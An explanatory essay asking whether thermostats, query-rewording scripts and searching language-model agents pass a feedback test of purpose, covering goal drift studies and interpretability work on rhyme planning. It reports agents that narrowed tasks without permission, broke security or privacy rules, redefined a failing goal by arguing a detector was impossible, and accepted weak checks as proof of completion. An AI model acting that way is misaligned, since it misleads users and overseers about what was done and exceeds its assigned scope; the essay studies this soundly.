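A loop can also reduce its measured error to zero and still fail because the standard has changed. Suppose the lighthouse search runs so long that the harness replaces the early context with a summary, and the summary leaves out "first lit before 1850". Corrow Island now meets every remaining condition, so the model gives it as the answer and stops, as a feedback system should when its measured error is zero. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that safety rules can be lost this way. A summary written to keep whatever is useful for the task may omit a rule that hasn't yet come up.

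Goal drift is an agent's departure from its original goal. *Technical Report* (2025) measured it over more than 100,000 tokens and found that every agent tested drifted more when the task was long, required adaptation, and pressured the agent to pursue something else.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. The measure of drift at each step was

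drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

An agent with 70 per cent of its budget in profitable stocks and 30 per cent in the others has a drift of 0.3. A drift of 0 means the agent is fully on target, and a drift of 1 means it has put its whole budget into the wrong stocks.

Over 30 steps GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models showed little or no drift. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. In a harder version, where the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from the history it inherited.

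Menon and colleagues count all of this as goal drift, but some of it is ordinary failure to correct. In the harder version, most models identified the right goal and spent new money on profitable stocks, but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Their standard hadn't changed, but they were reducing only part of the error.

An agent may also change the standard because it can't meet it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that tried to build a detector and, when its early attempts failed, wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The experimenters had required a paper and given the agent no way to decline, which may have pushed it to do this. Still, neither of the two agents in the study abandoned a failing approach and started again, although both reran experiments and added checks when reviews criticised their work. *Into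 the Unknown* (2026) reports similarly mixed behaviour in 64 attempts at open research problems. In 21 of them the agent narrowed the task without permission, and in 34 it recognised a shortfall but recorded it or worked around it instead of fixing it. The most common fault, in 58 attempts, was accepting weak checks as proof that the work was done.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in long conversations, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level at which it settled. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend putting the original task back into the context at intervals. But reminders may not be enough when an instruction conflicts with the model's existing preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents readily broke rules that worked against security or privacy, and broke them more often as the task went on. *Learning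 to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a separate model to detect and correct drift, because drift can build up through steps that each look reasonable.

The strongest agents of late 2026 keep to their assigned goals well. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, and their harnesses compressed the context several times. On large tasks, 100 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's work in the last quarter of the run still served the assigned goal. The share that followed its original plan fell to 91.4 per cent, but nearly all the unplanned work served the goal, often because the task had gained approved additions. Counting every departure from the plan as drift would have penalised the agent for adapting.

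### How often the best systems find the answer

The best systems now usually succeed on BrowseComp, where many weaker agents committed to an answer too early. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, ran its own test in August and got 89.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5. It compared budgets of 1, 5 and 25 rounds of searching and got the best result with 25.

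Memory accounts for some of this, since the models in *LiveBrowseComp* answered some such questions without searching, and newer models may have memorized more. But few questions of this kind can be answered with a single search, so scores near 90 per cent would be hard to reach unless later queries usually brought the model closer to the answer.

OpenAI also says that its earlier models sometimes took a user's mid-task message as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping track of both. In OpenAI's coding tool, the model can now keep notes and search its earlier context, so it can recover a condition that a summary left out. In the lighthouse search, it could use this to find the 1850 date again before answering "Corrow Island".

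A model that scores high on BrowseComp may still fail to correct an error someone else has introduced. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4 per cent on BrowseComp, but in invented worlds of fewer than 30 short documents, its score fell by 42 points when a user began with a wrong guess. BrowseComp doesn't test for this weakness because its questions include clues but no wrong guess.

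## Why do thermostats pass the test, and can it be tightened to exclude them?

The best searching models usually reach the answer on BrowseComp by correcting errors as they search, so they probably pass the feedback test on many of its questions. It is much more certain that a thermostat passes.

The heater with the 20-degree target fits every clause of the 1943 definition. Its behaviour is active if the fuel supply counts as part of the object, because the heat comes from the fuel. An observer can interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition, the room at 20 degrees. The difference between the room's temperature and the target controls when the heater runs. The thermometer's signal restricts the output, as Rosenblueth and colleagues require, by switching the heater off. The thermostat's behaviour is non-predictive on their scale, like the amoeba's, but it still counts as teleological.

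Two objections to thermostats passing the test are easy to confuse. One is that a thermostat has no purpose at all (or only serves somebody else's, as the philosopher Hans Jonas would put it). The other is that its purpose is too simple to matter.

The philosopher John Searle objected to crediting thermostats with beliefs, much as others object to crediting them with purpose. The computer scientist McCarthy (1979) had written in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that even thermostats can have beliefs. Searle called this his "all-time favourite in the literature of exaggerated claims" for computers, in a reaction reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024). When Searle asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, McCarthy credited it with three beliefs: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was fine as it was. Searle evidently thought this answer was self-refuting.

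If thermostats have no purpose, the test needs another condition to exclude them. If they have a purpose but it is too simple to matter, the test can stay as it is, but passing it is a small achievement.

### A thermostat made of text

A few lines of code can do with text what a thermostat does with heat. Suppose a user wants a page that contains the string "first lit in 1843". A script might work like this.

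1. Send the query "lighthouse opened 1843".
2. Look for the string in the page that comes back.
3. If the string is there, print the page and stop. Otherwise, replace one word of the query with a synonym from a list, send the new query and go back to step 2.

If the third query finds the page about Skell Rock, the record will look like a patient searcher's. The script also passes the intervention test, because if someone adds the string to the first page, the script stops there without sending a second query.

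The script's feedback is crude because the error is either present or absent. The error controls when the script stops but not what it tries next. With a small change, the script can count how many of the string's four words are missing from each page and keep a new synonym only if the count falls. Suppose the first page lacks two. The script changes "lighthouse" to "beacon", gets a page that lacks three, and changes the word back. It then replaces "opened" with "lit" and finds the full string. The third query uses "lighthouse" rather than "beacon" because of the measured error, so the error now controls both what the script tries next and when it stops.

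The script does not understand the words. It would also stop at a page that dismisses as a myth the claim that the tower was "first lit in 1843". Anyone who thinks a searching model is purposive because it rewords its queries until it finds something has to accept that the script is purposive too, or point to a further difference between them.

### Marbles and pendulums

Some definitions of purpose include things much simpler than thermostats. Several of the philosophers and biologists who took up the 1943 idea identified purpose by two outward signs, plasticity and persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines both. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, to stay on course for the outcome. A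 hunting falcon is both, since it can start from anywhere in a field and changes course when its prey moves.

A marble in a bowl also shows both signs. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. A damped pendulum returns to rest after every gust of wind. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls excluding such things the equilibrium problem. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, whose theory Bedau attacks, admitted that the two signs apply to nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

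Searches can have equilibria too. A program that always follows the most popular link on a page might end up at the same few pages from thousands of starting points and return to them after any detour. It would be plastic and persistent with respect to those pages, whatever the user had asked.

It is harder to say whether the marble passes the narrower 1943 test, which requires signals that control output. If the marble is released in a bowl of thick syrup, 5 centimetres from the lowest point, its speed is roughly proportional to its distance from that point. So if it covers half the distance in the first second, it covers half of what remains in the next. The distances are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 centimetres, the same numbers as the heater's errors with a gain of 0.5. A pendulum in air overshoots by less each time, as the heater does with a gain between 1 and 2.

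This resemblance is awkward for anyone who wants to call a search loop teleological. The search loop qualified only on the reading that requires control by the error but not signals from the goal. The marble comes close to qualifying on that reading too, because its distance from the bottom determines how it moves.

One thing that excludes the marble is the source of its energy. Whoever pushed it up the side gave it the energy that brings it down again, so its behaviour is passive, like that of a thrown ball. The energy a heater uses to warm a room doesn't come from the open window that cooled it.

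The marble also lacks a separate signal. Someone can cut the wire between a thermostat and a heater without damaging either, but this is impossible with the marble and bowl because the slope that makes the marble's position matter also pushes it back. A searching model is like the heater, since deleting a search result from its context cuts off the signal. *Bridge Evidence* did this thousands of times.

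Bedau suggests in a note that definitions based on negative feedback loops fail in much the same way as those based on plasticity and persistence. His counterexamples don't establish this, because none of them has a sensor. Suppose a light sensor tracks a pendulum's bob and adjusts the current in an electromagnet to bring the bob to rest. This pendulum passes the 1943 test, but it is now a servomechanism like the torpedo and no longer obviously purposeless.

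A lot therefore depends on what counts as a feedback signal. Wimsatt complained that both sides in the debate relied on an intuitive concept of feedback, and intuition helps little here. A physicist can describe the marble as a loop in which position determines force and force changes position, and by Ashby's criterion the feedback in that loop is negative. Requiring the signal to be separate from the power supply excludes the marble, but the distinction is not perfectly sharp, because in some steam-engine governors the same rods carry both the information about speed and the force that moves the valve.

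### Nagel's repair and Bedau's pendulums

Anyone who relies on plasticity and persistence alone needs another way to exclude the marble. Bedau considers two ways of avoiding the problem and rejects both.

The boldest response is to accept that marbles and pendulums are purposive. Nagel thought this would make the concept of purpose superfluous, because it would apply to almost everything. Bedau adds that it would give faulty systems the wrong goals. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but its thermometer reads 5 degrees low, it holds the room at 25, so its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 25 degrees.

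The other is to say that a system is purposive only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. But then nothing would have had a purpose before there were people, and undiscovered organisms would have none now. And caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. This objection also applies to the 1943 definition if "may be interpreted" means that an observer's interest is enough.

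Nagel himself tightened the test by requiring the variables to be independent. At any moment, each variable must be able to take any value within limits, regardless of the values of the others. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau examines what it might mean.

One way to tighten the test is to require that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes the marble and the simple pendulum. But Bedau describes a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. Temperature and gravity vary independently, so this pendulum meets the requirement. So does a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, because air pressure changes the balloon's height and so, very slightly, the pull of gravity. Yet neither pendulum has a purpose. Independent changes in length or air resistance affect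 most real pendulums, so these cases are not far-fetched.

Perhaps, then, the test should require two independent forces that restore the goal state. The rubber and balloon pendulums would fail, because only gravity brings them back. Nagel's favourite biological example would still pass, because the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, holding the concentration near 90 per cent. But Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it, which has no purpose even though both gravity and magnetism restore it.

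The test excludes the magnetic pendulum if it also requires the two forces to be coordinated. But this requirement also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood, not to the other.

Counting restoring forces also gives an odd result for thermostats. A thermostat that controls only a heater has one restoring force (unless heat leaking through the walls counts as another). Adding an air conditioner gives it a second, but it is hard to believe that this gives the thermostat a purpose it lacked before.

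Nagel may instead have meant that the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbing ones. In a pendulum, the laws of physics tie the two together. But a purposive system that works well also matches its corrections to its disturbances, so this version of the test excludes the kidneys and muscles along with the marble.

Nagel therefore amended it to ignore any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the engine's steam supply. When the governor is not connected to the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Only the connection makes one depend on the other, whereas in a pendulum the laws of nature are supposed to create the dependence.

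Bedau replies that if the bowl were shattered, a push on the marble would produce no matching push back. The balance in the intact bowl therefore also depends on how somebody arranged the parts, so the marble meets the amended condition just as the governor does.

A defender of Nagel could answer that disconnecting the governor leaves both the engine and the governor working, while shattering the bowl destroys the thing that pushed the marble. That difference is real, but it arises because the governor uses a separate signal and the bowl does not. A separate signal is a criterion of the 1943 test and has little to do with independent variables.

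The amended condition also makes purpose depend on what counts as a law of nature. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* that Nagel meant independence relative to the laws known at the time, and was content with that. In 1961, Nagel had already called it an open question whether the distinction between purposive and other systems had an objective basis. He noted that before Newton, people thought falling bodies and rising smoke were directed at goals.

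The last proposal Bedau considers is that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be too simple or direct. He rejects it with an absurd counterexample, in which one pendulum hangs from another in a gravity-free chamber, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the temperature of its rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes are now complicated and indirect, but the pendulum is no more purposive than before. McCarthy, who was far more willing to attribute mental qualities to machines, also rejected complexity as the criterion, because cars are more complex than thermostats but it is harder to ascribe beliefs or goals to them.

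### Does a purpose have to be good for something?

Bedau concludes that the marble has no purpose because it lacks value, not complexity, since its return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anyone. He tests this idea by imagining cases where the same motion is beneficial. In one, a creature keeps its balance with an organ like a marble in a bowl. In another, people use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. The marble moves exactly as before, but it now has a function and belongs to a purposive system. Making the surrounding system larger is not enough, since a simple equilibrium inside a complicated solar system still has no purpose.

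Bedau holds that something is good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, which has no interests even though it needs a steady supply of water. He treats value as necessary but not sufficient for purpose, and allows that this condition may be met if somebody believed or intended the behaviour to be of value.

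The value condition might solve the equilibrium problem, but it doesn't help someone who thinks thermostats have no purpose, because it doesn't exclude them. A thermostat benefits the people in the house, just as the governor in Bedau's own example benefits the people who use the engine. The query-rewording script also qualifies, as long as somebody wants the page.

The marble in the balance organ is probably not directed at anything itself, either. Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a clock's behaviour is purposeful, even though a clock is useful. Bedau can accept this, because he claims only that value is necessary. But then something other than value has to supply the direction, and feedback is an obvious candidate.

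A thermostat that nobody made is a harder case for Bedau. If its parts came together by accident in an uninhabited valley and kept a cave at 20 degrees, it would have no purpose on his view, because it benefits nobody and nobody meant it to. On the view that Tugby describes, being purposive depends on how a system is currently organised, so the cave thermostat could have a goal. Designers' intentions aren't decisive on that view either. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon whose mechanism directs it at innocent people, contrary to what its designer intended. Few people have firm intuitions about accidental thermostats, so the cave example doesn't settle which view is right.

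Another worry is that value can't explain purpose if a thing's good already depends on its purpose. Bedau replies that two ideas can help define each other and still be informative. He also denies that his view takes purpose out of the natural world, since a botanist can find out whether a plant is healthy.

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) offer an idea that is related to Bedau's but more testable. They argue that purposive activity in living things can go wrong, for instance by coming too late or in the wrong place. Blood should clot at an injury, but platelets, the cells that start the clot, cannot detect injuries directly. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury usually exposes. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, and argue that mistakes are possible because living things rely on markers.

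The script also relies on a marker, a string that usually indicates the right page. When that string appears in a denial, the script stops at the wrong page. A thermostat can make mistakes too, unlike a marble returning to the bottom of a bowl, because a faulty thermometer can cause it to heat a room that is already warm. But this is a mistake only by the standard somebody set on the dial, whereas Hill and colleagues' standards come from what an organism needs to survive.

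Looking inside the system might also tighten the test. Okasha thinks purposiveness can be an objective feature of the world only if purposive systems share some internal mechanism, and the best candidate he finds is an inner state that represents the goal. The system might, for example, compare this inner state with its actual state and change the actual state to match. But a thermostat nearly fits this description, since its dial setting represents a temperature, such as 20 degrees. Tugby doubts that simple systems literally contain representations. If he is right, the condition excludes thermostats, but applying it would then require a theory of representation that explains why whatever guides a salmon upstream counts as a representation when the dial setting does not.

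The test can be tightened to exclude marbles, but none of these conditions clearly excludes thermostats without raising another question that is at least as hard.

### The case for accepting the thermostat

McCarthy's answer to the objection that thermostats have no beliefs was more careful than his exchange with Searle suggests. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He defended ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat partly as a provocation, and considered it legitimate but only modestly useful, since people understand thermostats well without it.

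*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* ascribes three beliefs to the thermostat, one for each of its states: a degree too cold, a degree too hot, and in between. It also ascribes one goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about anything else, including whether the heat is on or who won the Battle of Waterloo. It also does not understand the concept of "too cold", because the structure of that phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

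McCarthy also had a way to avoid ascribing beliefs to everything. He preferred the account that ascribes the fewest beliefs while still explaining what a system does, so a stone that never changes or acts gets none. It is less clear how this rule applies to a marble in a bowl, which does move. But gravity and the shape of the bowl explain every marble's motion in the same way, whereas thermostats use quite different mechanisms. Some use a metal strip that bends and others use a chip, and "it acts as if the room is too cold" describes them all. McCarthy thought one benefit of ascribing beliefs was that the same description fits different mechanisms.

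Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can also help with repairs. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve that prevented a controller from turning off the hot water. Asking about beliefs separated faults in measurement from a fault in action. The same distinction is useful when a search fails, because an agent that never opened the right page has a different fault from one that read it and gave the wrong answer.

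Okasha reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a more radical view, seeing no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them. For Dennett, the only question is whether it is useful to study a system's behaviour in those terms. If Dennett is right, there is no further fact about whether a thermostat really wants the room at 20 degrees, so no such fact could support the complaint that it has no purpose.

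Okasha thinks Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line, but points out that clear cases can still exist on either side of a blurred one. His example is the *Portia* spider, which makes long detours to reach its prey and loses sight of the prey on the way. Experiments show that the spider chooses each turn by a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its view, although it looks as if it has surveyed the ground and planned a route. Describing this as planning would hinder anyone who wanted to know how the spider works.

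A thermostat can have a goal in a weak sense without planning anything. McCarthy recommended ascribing mental qualities one at a time, which seems sensible for purpose too. Calling a thermostat purposive means that measured error controls its behaviour, not that it cares about the temperature or has thought about it.

### How wide a range of disturbances?

Purposiveness may come in degrees, which is the most promising answer to the complaint that a thermostat's purpose, if it has one, is too simple to matter. Nagel and others allowed that systems can be more or less plastic and persistent, depending on the range of disturbances they compensate for. Some recent philosophers would even count the marble as minimally purposive.

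Bedau objects that having a purpose differs in kind from lacking one. His pendulum examples support this, since adding variables to a pendulum never gave it a purpose. But the feedback test can mark this difference in kind, because a system passes only if a signal carries the error to something that acts on it. We can then rank the systems that pass by the range of disturbances they can correct for.

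The range of disturbances a system can handle is better judged by kind than by counting individual disturbances. A thermostat copes with endlessly many outdoor temperatures, but they all reach it as a change in one number. It copes with a draught but not with a cut wire, a stuck valve or a thermometer in direct sunlight. There is no single correct way to sort disturbances into kinds, so a list of the kinds a system can handle is more useful to an engineer than a score.

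We learn little about a searching model from its passing the feedback test, because the script passes it too. We learn more from the list of disturbances each can overcome. If a page says that the lamp at Skell Rock "began its service in the spring of 1843", the script moves on, while a competent model can recognise the answer. If the user asks for the oldest striped lighthouse on an island, the script has no string to look for, but the model can work out what would count as an answer and compare several candidates.

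However, the model isn't better than the script on every item, because being able to use more kinds of information exposes it to more kinds of disturbance. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures*, a user's wrong hypothesis misled GPT-5.6 Sol and a long dead end misled Qwen3-Next. Neither would affect the script, which can't read the hypothesis and keeps no history.

Ordinary successes reveal little about this range. Okasha notes that clever experiments often make apparently intelligent animal behaviour look rather dumb, because it adapts only within narrow bounds. A model that always finds its answer on well-organised websites might adapt just as narrowly, and researchers would find out only by changing the websites.

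McCarthy's stuck valve suggests one such change. He wrote that a more advanced heating system would know whether its actions had succeeded, and would report failures and adapt to them. An experimenter could jam a search tool so that it returned the same page for every query. The script would still work through its whole list of synonyms. A model that responded to the repetition by trying another tool or telling the user that the search was broken would have handled a disturbance that neither the script nor the thermostat can handle.

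## What purposive behaviour does the test leave out?

The feedback test counts thermostats and a script that swaps synonyms as purposive, but it seems to exclude some behaviour that most people would readily call purposive. A snake that strikes at a frog gets no feedback that could correct the strike, and a scientist can spend years searching for something that doesn't exist. Language models do comparable things when they answer from memory or search for a document that nobody wrote.

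### Too fast to correct

Rosenblueth and colleagues give two animal examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback, a snake striking at a frog and a frog striking at a fly. They argue that the strike is probably too fast for feedback to correct it much, because nerve impulses would first have to travel from the retina to the central nervous system and set off further impulses to the muscles. The 1943 paper reports no measurements of this timing.

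On the strong reading, which makes feedback necessary for purpose, a snake's strike at a frog has no purpose. That is hard to believe, since the snake aims at the frog and eats it. On the weak reading, the strike is purposeful but lacks feedback. A defender of the strong reading could reply that a snake that misses may strike again from a better position, so the hunt as a whole contains feedback. But then a strike that hits the first time would be purposeful only because of what the snake would have done after a miss.

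An answer that a model writes from memory is like a single strike, because the model learns of no mistake before the user reads the answer. If the user objects, the model can use that feedback in its next reply, much as a second strike in a hunt can correct for the first. Training also involved feedback, but it came from errors on earlier text and carries no information about how this answer turned out.

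The snake visibly aims before it strikes, but a language model produces one token at a time and might start a sentence with no particular ending planned.

### Choosing the last word first

The best-known evidence that models sometimes plan an ending in advance comes from rhyming. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

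*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that they identify with concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and injected one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a word's feature made the model end its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The middle of the line could change too. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model might write "His hunger was a powerful habit". However, the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems.

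The interventions matter because predicting a later word from a model's internal activity doesn't show that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that anyone could predict the later outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation of the later word that causes it to produce that word (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning).

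The simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters usually wrote "an", while the smallest versions always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Making those features five times as strong often fixed the cases the models had got wrong. This is good evidence of planning, though only one word ahead.

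The evidence for planning a whole line is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen tried to push the larger Qwen models toward a new rhyme and succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. These models seem to start the line with little planning and then, near its end, take the rhyme sound from the first line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more optimistic. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters by adding a push to each model's internal activity at a single token:

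push = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines).

Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without the push, and with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it. Maar and colleagues also took second lines that models had written without any push, removed the last word, hid the first line and had the models fill in the missing word. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words led up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

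The word "universal" is justified only if the push acts on a plan, and it may not. Maar and colleagues tried the push at the last word of the first line and at the line break, and kept whichever worked better. At the last word, a push toward "-ight" may do little more than change how the model represents the sound of the first line. That would be closer to changing the task the model was given than to changing its plan.

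The line break is a better place to look, because it has no sound of its own. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced a model's internal state there with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the second lines then took the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, so those models didn't use the information at the line break, although Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from it. Jacopin made a similar swap in much smaller models, and 11 of 1,260 lines changed rhyme, against 4 without the swap. Jacopin takes this as a limit on where the 2025 finding applies, not a refutation of it.

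There is some evidence that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, plans. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an internal state into text and another tries to rebuild the state from that text. For Opus 4.6, the text mentions "rabbit" ahead of time. This is weaker evidence than an intervention would give, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong. In a test reported in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a system that began its training with implausible descriptions rebuilt the states almost as well as usual, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

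At least some models sometimes choose an ending and write toward it. The strong reading fits these models as poorly as it fits snakes, since they can direct their words at an ending without outside feedback.

### Does a model's own text feed back?

A rhyming line isn't entirely open-loop, because each word enters the context from which the model computes the next. An unsuitable word is therefore a disturbance that the model might compensate for. Hanna and Ameisen came close to testing this when they took lines written under a push toward a different rhyme, removed the last word, and let the models finish without the push. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. The disturbance was probably mild, though, since those lines hardly favoured the new rhyme.

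Written reasoning gives a model more opportunity to correct itself. Suppose it writes that 17 × 24 is 398, then checks by adding 340 and 68, gets 408, and replaces its answer. This behaviour passes the feedback test without any tool, because the first answer is the effect of an earlier action, the check measures the error, and the error leads to a correction.

Rereading can also pass a mistake along. In the log-file experiments, two small models acted on the reasoning in their context even when it contradicted the record of which file was locked. Maar and colleagues cite earlier work in which models given a hint toward a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify that answer. A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about its 2025 research, compares this to rhyming, in that the model picks the number a calculation should reach and then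 works out steps that lead to it. If so, each step brings the text closer to the suggested answer, whether or not that answer is true.

A model can catch a factual error by rereading only if it already has something to check the error against. Suppose it writes from memory that the Skell Rock lamp was first lit in 1843, when the true date is 1853. If it has also written that builders began the tower in 1850, rereading can expose the contradiction, though not which date is wrong. Recalling the lighthouse's history by another route might turn up the right date. But if everything in its training data pointed to 1843, checking from memory will confirm the mistake. Rechecking the timed robot's arithmetic likewise wouldn't reveal that its battery was low. A search result can supply information that the model doesn't already have.

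### The paper that nobody wrote

Suppose a user asks a searching model for a paper about the Skell Rock lamp. The user remembers reading the paper, but nobody ever wrote it. The model tries the title, then some likely journals, then the bibliographies of related papers, and finally reports that it can't find the paper. Anyone watching would say the model was looking for it.

Tugby's *Teleology* gives the similar example of scientists who search for an element that doesn't exist. This is part of the problem of failure, which is that behaviour can be directed at a goal it never reaches. Definitions based on success have trouble with such cases. Plasticity requires more than one route to an outcome, and there is no route to a nonexistent element. Negative feedback seems to have the same trouble if it requires signals from the target, because a nonexistent target sends none.

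The feedback test can count an ordinary failure as purposive because it depends on what controls the behaviour, not on whether the behaviour succeeds. For example, the 1943 machine passes even though it overshoots its light more and more widely. The search for the missing paper can also pass if control by the error is enough, because the user's description sets the standard, and the description exists even though the paper doesn't. Some philosophers similarly hold that a system's inner representation of its goal can take the place of a missing target. Tugby's doubts about representations in simple systems have less force here, since the user's request is in the model's context as text.

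Negative feedback is supposed to drive actions that reduce the error, but when a model searches for a paper that nobody wrote, no query can bring it closer. The natural reply is that the queries would have reduced the error if the paper had existed.

### What the model would have done

This reply defines a goal by what a system would do in other circumstances. Tugby discusses a dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. Nobody opens the door, but the dog would leave if somebody did. By the same reasoning, the model was looking for the paper if it would have found it, by one route or another, had the paper been there. An experimenter who controls the search index can check this by planting such a paper and running the search again.

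Tugby thinks this is probably the best option for anyone who wants to explain goals without presupposing them, but argues that simple versions face counterexamples. In some, the system would lose its goal just when it could achieve it. The dog might feel the cold outside and decide to stay in the cave. In a search loop, the planted paper might be so long that the harness replaces the earlier context with a summary that omits the user's request. The model would then fail to deliver the paper, although it had been looking for it. A defender can add the condition that the system keeps the relevant internal properties, as the philosopher David Lewis did for dispositions such as fragility. For the model, this means that the request stays in the context.

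That condition doesn't help with obstacles outside the system. Tugby imagines a bird of prey that hunts to kill but only wounds its prey because unusual shadows disorientate the bird. A paywall could likewise stop the model from reaching the planted paper without changing the model or its context.

Other systems would produce the right outcome without having the goal. Lewis's example is a foam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would provoke someone nearby into tearing it apart. A program that downloads every document in a collection, and retries whenever a download fails, would also get the planted paper without looking for it in particular.

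Adding "unless something gets in the way" to the definition doesn't help much, because nobody could list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the model would have found the paper unless something had stopped it, which is true of anything, including a thermostat. Restricting the definition to ideal conditions doesn't help much either, since we would need to know the goal to know which conditions were ideal.

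Tugby also asks what makes claims such as "the dog would have left" true. If the dog would have left because it wanted to get out, the definition uses a goal to explain a goal. This worry is weaker for a language model that searches, because an engineer can describe the parameters, context and harness that determine its behaviour without mentioning goals.

The counterexamples weaken the definition more than the experiment. Tugby allows that what a system would do can be evidence of its goal. If an experimenter planted the paper in a hundred varied searches and the model found it in 85, that would be good evidence, and the experimenter could check the other 15 for paywalls and lost requests. Tugby mentions a similar and promising account of dispositions, on which a thing has a disposition if it would behave as expected in a suitable proportion of cases. But somebody still has to decide what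 proportion is suitable, and the program that downloads everything would pass.

### A goal as a disposition

Tugby suggests reversing the explanation. A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks, and its fragility explains why it would break if someone dropped it. Goal-directedness may be a similar disposition that can operate from different starting points and work around obstacles. Failure is then unsurprising, because many things never do what they are disposed to do. A model can be disposed to find papers that fit a description even when no paper fits the description it has.

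A drawback of this view is that it treats being directed at an end as a basic feature of the world, and so doesn't explain goals in other terms. Critics also ask how a disposition can be directed at an event that never happens. Tugby answers that it is directed at a type of event, such as breaking, and that types exist even if they have no instances. That answer will not persuade anyone who doubts that types without instances exist.

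Impossible goals are harder still. If a user asks for the largest prime number, no system can be disposed to find it, because there isn't one. Tugby thinks the account may cover physically impossible goals, such as travelling faster than light, but leaves open whether logically impossible ones need a separate explanation. Asking what the model would have done if there had been a largest prime doesn't help much. The feedback test handles this case more easily, because a program could try one prime after another and reject each when it found a larger one, and the error would control every step.

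### Answering from memory and searching

The problem of failure matters less than it first seems when comparing a model that searches with one that answers from memory. A model whose search finds nothing can still pass the feedback test, while a model that answers from memory without checking fails it even when the answer is right.

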